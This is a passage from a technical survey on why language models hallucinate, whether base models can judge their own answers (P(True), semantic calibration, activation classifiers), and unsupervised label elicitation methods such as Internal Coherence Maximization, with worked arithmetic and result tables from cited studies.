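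The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. When the judge accepts an error as valid, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), because errors make up half the questions and each is equally likely. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other kind of mistake is to reject a valid string. Let B be the set of strings at or below the threshold. Valid strings make up half the quiz, so these mistakes contribute p(B)/2 to err_iiv, or p(B) after doubling. By the definition of δ, the model must give B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid strings, because B contains at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

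The bound is useful only if δ is small, and ordinary training tends to make it small. Suppose the probability of every string above the threshold is multiplied by a factor s, and all probabilities are then rescaled to total 1. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss with respect to s is the model's total probability for those strings minus the corpus's total, and the size of this difference is δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly different s would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment will tend to learn it. Training matches a model's next-word probabilities to the frequencies in its corpus in the same way.

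A model can avoid these errors if it doesn't have to predict text accurately. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, nor does one that only recites its training texts, but both have a large δ when the corpus contains much else. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable for all language models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

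### What the bound says about judgement

The inequality also works in the opposite direction. Rearranged, it puts a ceiling on the judge's mistakes:

err_iiv ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ)/2

If the same model generated errors only 5% of the time, using its probabilities to classify the quiz strings would get at most 3.25% of them wrong. A base model that predicts well and rarely errs must therefore be able to separate valid strings from random errors, even if its training never included a labelled error. This doesn't contradict the detection theorem, because the theorem requires a judge to find even a single falsehood among infinitely many outputs, while the quiz measures only the average score on a finite set of strings.

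Random errors make the quiz easy, however. The individual falsehoods that a model is most likely to produce are the ones to which it assigns high probability, and the judge accepts them as valid for that reason. A judge can therefore score well on the quiz and still miss the model's most likely errors.

A bad score is equally limited as evidence, because err_iiv describes only one judge. Another method might get better judgement out of the same model, or a different model might learn more from the same data. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with two openings, "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of...", and two endings, "her mind" and "his mind". An old trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. Those are "out of" in both cases, so it must choose the wrong ending at least half the time on average. The corpus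 contains the evidence needed to choose correctly, but the model can't use the first word of the sentence, so labelling the wrong endings wouldn't help.

### Facts seen only once

Some errors come from missing evidence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) studies arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts. One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't read about that lunch can't work out where it took place.

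The share of statements in the training data whose fact occurs only once approximates the probability that the next statement from the same source will contain a fact missing from the data. Each of those statements would be new relative to the rest of the data, because no other statement contains the same fact. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would then be about people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. A calibrated model gives such statements about the same total probability as the source does, but the corpus doesn't show which dates are right. If the model picks a date at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so almost 20% of its birthday statements should be wrong.

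Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to questions and to answers of "I don't know". For N training examples, let sr be the share that give the only answer in the data to their question, and let m be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9% with a billion training examples, but only 7.7% with a million, where the third term is still large. The bound is close to the best possible, because a model could memorise the answers it has seen, say "I don't know" as often as the corpus does, and otherwise guess. This model would be perfectly calibrated, and with enough data its error rate would be no higher than about sr.

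How often that model admits ignorance depends on how often writers do. People seldom start a sentence about someone's birthday to say that they don't know it. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that when an opening has no true completion, a model is unlikely to break off and retract it if the training data contains no such retractions.

Labelled errors would help very little with these facts. Learning that a stranger's birthday is not 3 March still leaves 364 possible dates, whereas one correct statement gives the date. A judge can, however, usefully learn that it has no basis for choosing a date. The bound limits what a calibrated model writes, not what it can recognise, so it doesn't prevent a base model from learning this. Kalai and Vempala say that their result is compatible with evidence that models can often identify their own hallucinations.

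The argument doesn't cover every kind of falsehood either. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules, or to misstate facts that the corpus repeats. They count references to books and articles among these repeated facts, because most publications appear in several places, such as catalogues and their authors' web pages. Models have still often invented references, so these errors need another explanation, possibly that the model has too little capacity to store all the real ones.

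### Perfect judges and useful ones

The detection theorem treats a model as a fixed set of possible outputs, which fits real language models badly. With plain sampling, a typical model gives every string some probability, however small, so its set of outputs includes every falsehood, and the judge's question has the same answer for every such model. The theorem is informative only for a system that excludes some outputs, for example by cutting off improbable words.

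Even then, the required standard is far from what a user needs. In the example with one missing number, the judge fails because it can't tell whether a single output among infinitely many is false, but a user would be happy with that model. A judge can also meet the standard and be useless, because the theorem doesn't limit how long the judge may be wrong before it settles.

The adversary's freedom to order the examples matters less than the choice of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that the limits they proved for learners that must cover a whole language also apply when the examples are drawn at random from a distribution. A judge can succeed with correct examples alone if every candidate for K is the set of multiples of some number, but not if it must allow for any single exception. Nobody has a list of candidates for the truths expressible in English, so we can't use the theorem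 to determine how much a particular model could learn about them.

### Errors that the corpus already marks

A real corpus contains incorrect examples as well as correct ones. Web text includes unmarked falsehoods, which make judgement harder to learn. It also includes corrections, hostile reviews, lists of common misconceptions and exam answers with a teacher's marks. These texts pair claims with statements that the claims are wrong.

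The loss turns such a passage into a labelled example. Suppose a page shows a pupil's answer, "7 × 8 = 54", followed by the teacher's comment, "Wrong". The usual training update raises the score of "Wrong" at that point and lowers that of "Correct", much as training a classifier with those two labels would. To predict teachers' comments well across many exams, a model has to learn some of what makes answers right or wrong.

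But the same page also trains the model to write the mistake, because the loss includes the tokens of "7 × 8 = 54" and the update makes them more probable in that context. The model can learn both to label the answer wrong and to produce it, so labels in the corpus improve its judgement more than its writing.

These labels are much less complete and reliable than the ones in the theorem. They cover the mistakes that people bother to discuss, so a popular myth may have thousands of corrections while a wrong birthday in an obituary has none. Some corrections are wrong, and reviewers disagree about quality even when they agree about facts. The model has to learn which judgments are reliable using only the rest of the corpus.

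A critic could object that a teacher's mark is still human feedback, and that the corpus only moves it to an earlier stage. That is true, and it rules out the strongest version of the opposite view, in which judgement comes from correct text alone. But the common claim is that a base model has no check on its output until someone grades that output, and the teacher was grading a pupil's work.

### Manufactured errors

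Software can also make labelled errors without human feedback, by damaging good text. If it replaces the date in a true statement about a birthday with one chosen at random from the whole year, the result is false 364 times out of 365. It could produce millions of such statements and label them all as errors, and about 0.3% of the labels would be wrong. The random errors in the Is-It-Valid quiz are similar.

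Labeling random replacements as errors doesn't avoid the detection theorem, because it relies on knowing in advance that most alternatives are false. If K contains every number but one, replacing a number in K with another almost always gives another number in K, so the labels are useless. The method works for birthdays because wrong dates far outnumber right ones, which is also why |V|/|E| is small in the bound. A story or a piece of advice may have many good alternatives, so a random change is less likely to produce an error.

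A judge that trains on damaged text may also learn only to recognise signs of how the text was produced. For example, classifiers easily spotted many of the first machine-written endings for HellaSwag. A classifier can score well this way without any grasp of whether the events make sense, so it may accept a fluent mistake of the kind people make, such as giving someone's baptism date as their birthday.

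## Can a base model judge its own answers when asked?

When asked, a base model can often tell right from wrong short factual answers, as long as the prompt contains worked examples. The evidence that it can judge longer writing is much weaker. Plain sampling does not use this ability.

### Asking for P(True)

The small base models that Kauf and colleagues tested mostly failed when asked directly about plausibility, but the prompts included no worked examples. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) got better results from Anthropic's base models by turning the judgement into a next-token prediction. They gave the model a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and sampled an answer at temperature 1. They then put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, listed the options "(A) True" and "(B) False",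 and ended with the words "The proposed answer is:". The probability the model then gives to option A is called P(True).

This puts the whole judgement into one token, so the answer's length, its wording and competing paraphrases don't directly affect the score.

The models had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The tasks were answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), doing arithmetic, supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and writing Python functions (HumanEval). In almost all cases, larger models judged their own answers more accurately. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

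Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, whatever the answer. It became much better calibrated when the prompt opened with 20 other questions from the same task, each with a proposed answer and the right verdict. Showing the model several of its own samples also helped. In one prompt, the model has to judge the answer "James Monroe" to the question of who was the third president, after seeing the samples James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. Seeing "Jefferson" among the alternatives makes the mistake easier to detect. The samples helped a lot with short answers but less with mathematical solutions and code, where alternatives are harder to compare.

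Models judge their own answers less accurately than answers written by people. Kadavath and colleagues also tested answers taken from multiple-choice exams, and the largest model's judgments were well calibrated except near 0 and 100%, where it was overconfident. Models of every size were also better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong than larger models' answers. One would expect this if the mistakes a model typically makes are ones it also judges to be correct.

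### Ranking answers and calibration

The worked examples improved calibration much more than they improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

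Suppose two right answers have P(True) values of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have values of 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect ranking is 1.

A model can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. If it gives every right answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.50, its AUROC is 1, but its probabilities are badly calibrated. If 70% of its answers are right and it gives every answer 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and its scores don't help decide which answers to trust. The Brier score combines both measures. It is the average squared difference between P(True) and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

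If the examples mainly correct the model's calibration, then it could already largely rank its answers, and it mostly learned from the examples how to express that ranking as a probability. The comparison is imperfect because when Kadavath and colleagues took no examples from the task, they generally still used a fixed prompt with six examples of mixed kinds.

### Longer answers

*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared asking a model to judge its answers with scoring them by their probability. The paper used Google's PaLM-2 Large, but doesn't say whether it was a base model. The researchers sampled four answers to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and each method chose the answer it scored highest. Another model, which agrees with human ratings of truthfulness 90 to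 95% of the time, then marked the chosen answers. The AUROC measures how well each method's scores ranked truthful chosen answers above untruthful ones across questions.

| Method of scoring | Chosen answers marked true | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the answer | 48% | 0.40 |
| Log-likelihood per token | 53% | 0.50 |
| Picking the best of the four by letter | 58% | 0.53 |
| The same, with "None of the above" added | 58% | 0.73 |
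| Asking about one answer at a time | 59% | 0.74 |

An AUROC of 0.40 means that false answers tended to have higher log-likelihoods than true ones. TruthfulQA makes this result likely because its questions are about misconceptions that people often write down. Asking the model about one answer at a time worked much better, but the question was whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", which is broader than whether it was true.

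Picking by letter found good answers but ranked them poorly across questions. If two of the four answers are true, they have to share the probability, and if all four are false, the model still has to pick one. Adding "None of the above" solves the second problem. Kadavath and colleagues had found that replacing a normal exam answer with this option made accuracy and calibration worse, because their models chose it too rarely. Ren and colleagues only used the option's probability to rank answers, so it could always be too low as long as it was higher when the chosen answer was wrong.

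These good results did not extend to summaries. On 1,000 Reddit posts, asking the model whether a summary was concise and comprehensive gave an AUROC of 0.52, and log-likelihood per token gave 0.53. The model's judgement may have been somewhat better than this, because the labels came from a reward model that predicts human ratings correctly only 71% of the time, and label errors push any score towards 0.5. Asking also failed on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.48 for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that had already been post-trained.

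### Predicting an outside judge's scores

Open-ended writing, such as a summary or a piece of advice, has no single right answer, so *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used scores from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade outputs. The judge, GPT-5.4, graded each answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote an answer and then predicted the judge's five grades, after seeing a few examples of the format.

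The researchers call their measure calibration, but it measures how close the predictions are to the judge's grades. For each answer, they average the five errors, ignoring their signs, to get the mean absolute error (MAE), and compute:

score = (1 − MAE/9)²

Before any training on the task, the base model scored 0.63 on the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of graded answers, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues call this performance well above chance and conclude that the base model already had the ability to judge answers.

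However, random digits would be a weak baseline. If the judge's grades were spread evenly from 0 to 9, random digits would score about 0.41, while always answering 5 would miss by 2.5 on average and score at least 0.52. The base model scored 0.517 and 0.504 on two of the three benchmarks, so it may have done no better there than a constant guess. The study doesn't report how a constant guess would score on the real grades, but the researchers say that middling grades dominate open-ended answers, so a well-chosen constant would probably score above 0.52.

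One of the researchers' examples shows that a model can get a fairly high score on this measure without judging its answer at all. The base model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle, a type with its magazine behind the trigger. It gave itself 8 for helpfulness and 8 for correctness, while the judge gave 2 and 1. Over all five grades, its average error was 3.4, for a score of 0.39. Giving 5 for every grade would have scored 0.54. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a confident error, so it isn't typical.

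A second result has the same weakness. On HelpSteer2, the judge's grade was among the base model's five most probable digits 77% of the time. Five of the ten digits chosen at random would include it half the time, and the five most common grades would include it more often than that.

Training on 160 prompts improved the predictions. It alternated between rewarding good answers that came with accurate predictions and training the model directly on the judge's grades. The score rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on HelpSteer2 and from about 0.51 to 0.61 on the two hardest benchmarks. The gains also appeared when two other LLM judges did the grading, but there were no human graders. Learning which grades the judge usually gives could explain part of the gain but not all of it, because the trained model was accurate across the whole range of grades. The untrained model predicted middling grades adequately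 and did worse on very high and very low ones, as a constant guess would.

The training used only 160 prompts, but the model went through them 15 times and wrote eight answers to each prompt every time, so the judge graded up to 19,200 answers. The claim that this training merely brought out an existing ability would be stronger if the untrained model had clearly beaten a constant guess. The claim is also weak for Llama-3-8B, because that base model scored only 0.36 and 0.39 on the two hardest benchmarks before training, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge.

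### Agreement among a model's own answers

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking it to judge its answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The share of samples in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where 70% of its samples agree, the most common answer is right about 70% of the time. Counting samples by meaning avoids paraphrase competition because nobody has to list every possible wording.

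The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones were calibrated about as well as the large ones. The prompts contained five worked examples, which showed the style of answer but did not label any answers as right or wrong.

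Next-token training has no term for the meaning of an answer, so this result needs an explanation. Suppose that on questions where the model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by a factor e^τ and rescaling. If c is the confidence and a is the accuracy, the average loss changes by:

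−aτ + ln(1 − c + ce^τ)

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a, or 0.1 here, so making τ slightly negative lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at τ = −0.44, where the confidence has fallen to 0.6 and the average loss per question is 0.023 lower than at τ = 0. Changing τ can lower the loss exactly when confidence differs from accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence in general, and conjecture that base training finds any improvement of this kind that the model can easily learn. The argument resembles the one for δ in the Is-It-Valid bound, but applies to groups of answers with the same meaning.

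To make the adjustment while writing, the model must be able to predict, before its first word, how likely it is to give each answer. This is easy when the question asks for the capital of France, but hard when it is a mathematics problem with many steps. The researchers tested the idea by training small additions to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of their final answers from the question alone. The original model tended to be well calibrated where these predictions were easy to learn.

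Base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems were poorly calibrated, as the theory predicts. They were underconfident on GSM8K, where their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others. The most common answer was therefore more likely to be right than a single sampled answer.

Semantic calibration doesn't show that a model can identify its own mistakes. Software outside the model collects and compares the 50 answers. A model with the same confidence on every question could be perfectly calibrated. If most of a model's samples repeat a misconception, their agreement doesn't reveal the mistake.

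### Classifiers trained on activations

A model's internal activity (its activations) may contain the information needed to predict a mistake even if neither its words nor its samples reveal it clearly. Researchers look for this information by training a classifier on the activations, as Kauf and colleagues did for plausibility.

Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, checked them against the known answers, and trained an added output to predict the share that were correct. They also trained the rest of the model at the same time, so the result doesn't isolate what the model had learned in base training.

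The 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. After training on trivia alone, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on Python functions, 0.62 on GSM8K and 0.61 on LAMBADA, and its probabilities were often badly calibrated on new kinds of task. Training on three more tasks, not including GSM8K, raised its GSM8K score to 0.75.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. The model assigned an 18% probability to knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%, although the P(IK) training had included no such articles.

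Such a classifier might learn only which questions are hard in general. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different corpora, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions it got right than to those the other got right (0.46 against 0.41 for the first model, and 0.48 against 0.41 for the second). The predictions therefore contain some information about the particular model, but the difference is small.

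Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *IntroLM*, left the model's writing unchanged. They added a special token after the prompt and trained a classifier on the activations at that token, along with small changes to the model that apply only there. With Qwen3-8B, which they don't describe as the base version, the classifier predicted success on question-answering benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.90. DeBERTa-v3-large, a separate classifier given the same prompts, scored 14 points lower. Some of that difference may reflect self-knowledge, but Qwen3-8B is also much better at understanding text. Both methods need answers marked right or wrong, so they show that the information can be extracted with feedback, but not that the model uses it without feedback.

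### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training often makes a model overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on demonstrations, and one also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs to teach a model to favour the preferred one. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. Training on demonstrations uses the same loss as base training, so it still rewards probabilities that match frequencies. A reward for correct answers doesn't, because if one answer is right 70% of the time and any other answer less often, a model collects the most reward by giving the first answer every time.

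Some of the damage can be easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) seemed very badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. At that temperature, a probability of 95% on one of two options becomes 76%. For a true-or-false question, changing the temperature doesn't affect the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same. In such a case, post-training has exaggerated the model's probabilities without destroying their ranking. The researchers warn that more intensive training might do damage that changing the temperature can't repair.

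### Using the judgement while writing

The simplest way to use a model's judgement to improve its answers is to sample several, have the model judge them and discard the ones it rejects. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the answers it keeps are right. The improvement, here 24 percentage points, is called the generation-verification gap.

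Kadavath and colleagues found such a gap when they kept only answers with a P(True) above 50%, and it grew with model size. They concluded that verification was improving faster than generation. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied several model families and found that one version of the gap grew steadily with the amount of compute used in pretraining. But filtering cannot help when every sampled answer to a question is wrong.

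Asking a model to revise its answer is riskier than filtering, because revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If 90% of the first answers are right and revision makes 5% of those wrong, it has to fix 45% of the originally wrong answers to keep accuracy from falling. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that revision sometimes made their answers worse.

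Revision did help in the experiment by Ren and colleagues, who had PaLM-2 criticise and rewrite each of its TruthfulQA answers. The share of chosen answers marked true rose from 59% to 66% when the model judged one answer at a time. More than 40% of the first answers were false, so revision had more false answers to fix and fewer true ones to spoil than on a test where the model is usually right. The prompts also told the model to look for false statements, which may have made the task much easier because TruthfulQA tests misconceptions.

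Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have since made the 2023 finding out of date as a general limit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a base model began to re-examine and change its own earlier steps after training that rewarded correct final answers, with no demonstrations of how to check its work. The rewards came from automatic checks, so this isn't self-correction without feedback. But the checks graded only the final answer and its format, and this kind of training can only reinforce what a model already sometimes writes, so the base model must have had at least the beginnings of the habit of revising its steps.

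### Whether the examples are already feedback

A sceptic could object that none of these base models was free of feedback. Somebody had to supply the verdicts in the 20 worked examples of a P(True) prompt. The training corpus also contains marked homework and corrected claims, and recent web text includes chatbot conversations in which users complain about the answers or thank the model for them.

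The objection about prompts holds for calibration, since P(True) is hard to use as a probability without examples. It is less convincing for ranking, which the examples improved much less. Twenty verdicts about other questions can't teach a model the facts it needs to judge a new trivia answer. Semantic calibration did not depend on verdicts in the prompt.

Chatbot transcripts can't explain the results from 2022 either, because Kadavath and colleagues published them months before ChatGPT was released. They might explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. By the time Alibaba trained it, the web held a great deal of chatbot output and discussion of its quality, and a model trained on this text may have learned how LLM judges tend to grade.

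The influence of marked homework and corrections is harder to rule out, because every large corpus contains them. To find out how much a base model's judgement depends on them, researchers would have to remove such passages from a corpus, train a new model on the rest and measure its P(True), which none of these studies attempted.

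## Can a model be trained on its own judgement, without labels?

Researchers can train a model on its own judgement without labels, and on some standard tests this has matched training on correct labels. It works when the model already has the concept the researchers want and no other concept stands out more in the data. Rewarding a model for its confidence, or for agreement among its own answers, is riskier because accuracy usually rises at first and collapses later.

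### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The method takes a list of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" for each of several thousand solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for the set of true-or-false labels that is most coherent according to a base model.

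Coherence here depends mainly on mutual predictability. The software hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels as worked examples, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every claim in the labelled set D and adds the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other claims and labels in D)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. A high total suggests that the labels follow a single idea the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness. But labelling every claim "True" would also make each label easy to guess. The researchers therefore add a rule of logical consistency, for instance that two different answers to the same problem can't both be correct, and I(D) counts the contradictions. The full score is:

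U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

The number α sets how much predictability counts, and the researchers started with 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. Claim 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and claim 2 is the reverse. Claim 3 is that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and claim 4 is the reverse. The table uses made-up probabilities to show the arithmetic. Each contradiction counts twice because I(D) includes every pair in both orders.

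| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50·P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | -21.1 | 0 | -21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | -71.3 | 0 | -71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.50 | -138.6 | 0 | -138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | -10.3 | 4 | -14.3 |

Among the labellings without contradictions, the one that fits the ordinary idea of harmlessness scores best. Reversing all four labels gives a scheme that is still coherent but less natural. Labelling everything true scores higher than any labelling without contradictions, because the penalty of 4 for its contradictions is small compared with differences that α multiplies by 50. Wen and colleagues had the same problem in practice. Maximising U alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

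Trying every possible set of labels is feasible for four claims, which have only 16, but not for 2,560 claims. The search starts by labelling about eight claims at random. At each step it picks a claim, preferably one that the consistency rule links to a labelled claim, and gives it the label the model finds most probable. If this creates a contradiction, the search tries each permitted combination of labels for the two claims and picks the one with the highest score. It then accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks. A fall of 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps.

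Suppose claim 1 is randomly labelled "True" at the start, and the model then gives claim 2 the same label. The repair step compares the two ways of labelling just one of them true and selects the one in which honesty is more harmless, which removes the bad starting label. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

### Results on three tasks

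The researchers then fine-tuned the same base model on the labels it had produced. On GSM8K, the model had to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, and on TruthfulQA, whether an answer was true. On Alpaca, a collection of user requests with pairs of responses, it had to judge which response was more helpful and harmless.

| Task and base model | Direct question, no training | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on reference labels |
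|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca, Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the reference labels were the correct ones. For Alpaca, they were human preferences, with one person judging each pair, while the test used the majority view of four people. On Alpaca, ICM therefore beat noisy individual labels at predicting a group's opinion, which is easier than beating careful human judgement.

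The method can also do better than people on tasks where people are poor judges. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators correctly identified the man's post 60% of the time. A model using ICM labels reached 80%, about the same as a model using correct labels.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the models were simply insensitive to bad labels. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until the accuracy matched ICM's. Models given these labels did worse than models given ICM's labels, so ICM's mistakes were less harmful than random ones. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's mistakes are consistent with the model's own understanding of the task.

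### Why direct questions do so much worse

The same base models score near chance when asked directly but score well after ICM. These results are compatible because a direct question tests more than whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Judging solutions separately also requires a sensible cutoff. Suppose a model gives a correct solution a 60% chance of being right and an incorrect solution 55%. With a cutoff of 50%, it labels both correct and gets one of the two labels right. If only one solution can be labelled correct, choosing the one with the higher probability gets both labels right.

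Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute much of ICM's performance to this rule in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They asked a model about each claim directly, kept "True" only for the most probable answer to each problem, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. On GSM8K and Alpaca, this performed almost as well as training on the reference labels, without any search.

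A base model also has to work out what the task is. Worked examples help with this even when their labels are random. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label did nearly as well as several with correct ones. Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, so the examples probably help by showing what kind of answer to give.

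Accuracy on GSM8K reached only about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues closed most of this gap by bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims, then labels claims again using those labels as worked examples. Two rounds were usually enough.

Part of the original weakness came from a stray space at the end of the ICM prompts. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so after "The capital of France is" with an extra space, the model tends to write a number instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved results a little on direct questions and more on prompts with random examples.

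The same researchers had trouble reproducing ICM itself. When they ran the official code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 pairs. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The compute ICM needs also grows with the square of the number of claims, because each step rechecks every label.

The TruthfulQA result has a separate flaw, because the consistency rule used the answer key. The rule required answers with the same correct label to receive the same label from the model. If all the answers listed for a question are false and the model is sure about one of them, the rule gives the others the same label. The score of 90.9% may therefore overstate what the model could do without the answer key.

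### Training an assistant

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model. They collected 5,000 pairs of outputs, each with the claim that output A was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than output B. The pairs were too long to fit together in a prompt, so they split them into groups, fine-tuned the model on all but one group, and used it to relabel the group left out.

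A reward model was trained on these labels to score outputs, and reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to earn high scores. A second assistant was trained the same way, except that its reward model learned from Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants performed about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, and it learned about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

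Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded this comparison, so the result doesn't show that people would like the two assistants equally. The reward models were also tested directly. With 5,000 pairs, the Claude 4 Sonnet version that learned from human labels was more accurate on average than the ICM version, which scored 79%. Its lead was clearest on two difficult sets, where it scored 66% and most of the other reward models were near chance.

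### Where the information comes from

If nobody supplies labels, the information in ICM's labels has to come from somewhere. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, trace it to base training. They consider a complete set of answers, one for each question, and define its coherence as the logarithm of its joint probability:

coherence = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

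Each answer here counts as evidence about the next. The total log probability of the answers, with its sign reversed, is the length in bits of the shortest code for the whole set, if the code uses the model's probabilities. Coherent sets of answers are therefore the ones the model can compress most.

ICM's objective is slightly different. It scores how well the model predicts each label from all the others, so a set of labels can score well even if it is improbable as a whole. Suppose two claims must have the same label, and a model gives a 90% probability to both being true and 10% to both being false. Each label then follows with certainty from the other, so "True, True" and "False, False" both get a perfect score for mutual predictability, although their coherence is −0.15 bits and −3.3 bits respectively.

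The main theorem concerns a learner with N correct labels and any number of questions without labels. The learner picks the set of answers π with the highest value of accuracy on the N labels minus this penalty:

√[(−2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

P(π) is the probability of the set before the learner sees any labels, and δ is the permitted risk that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 labels and δ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.32 for a set that takes 100 bits and 0.63 for one that takes 400. The longer set would need to match about 31 percentage points more of the labels to be preferred.

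Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this type, the P closest in KL divergence to the process behind the correct answers gives the best worst-case guarantee. They then argue, but do not prove, that a pretrained language model is the closest available approximation to that process. But if a corpus repeats a misconception often enough, a set of answers based on it may take fewer bits to encode than the correct answers.

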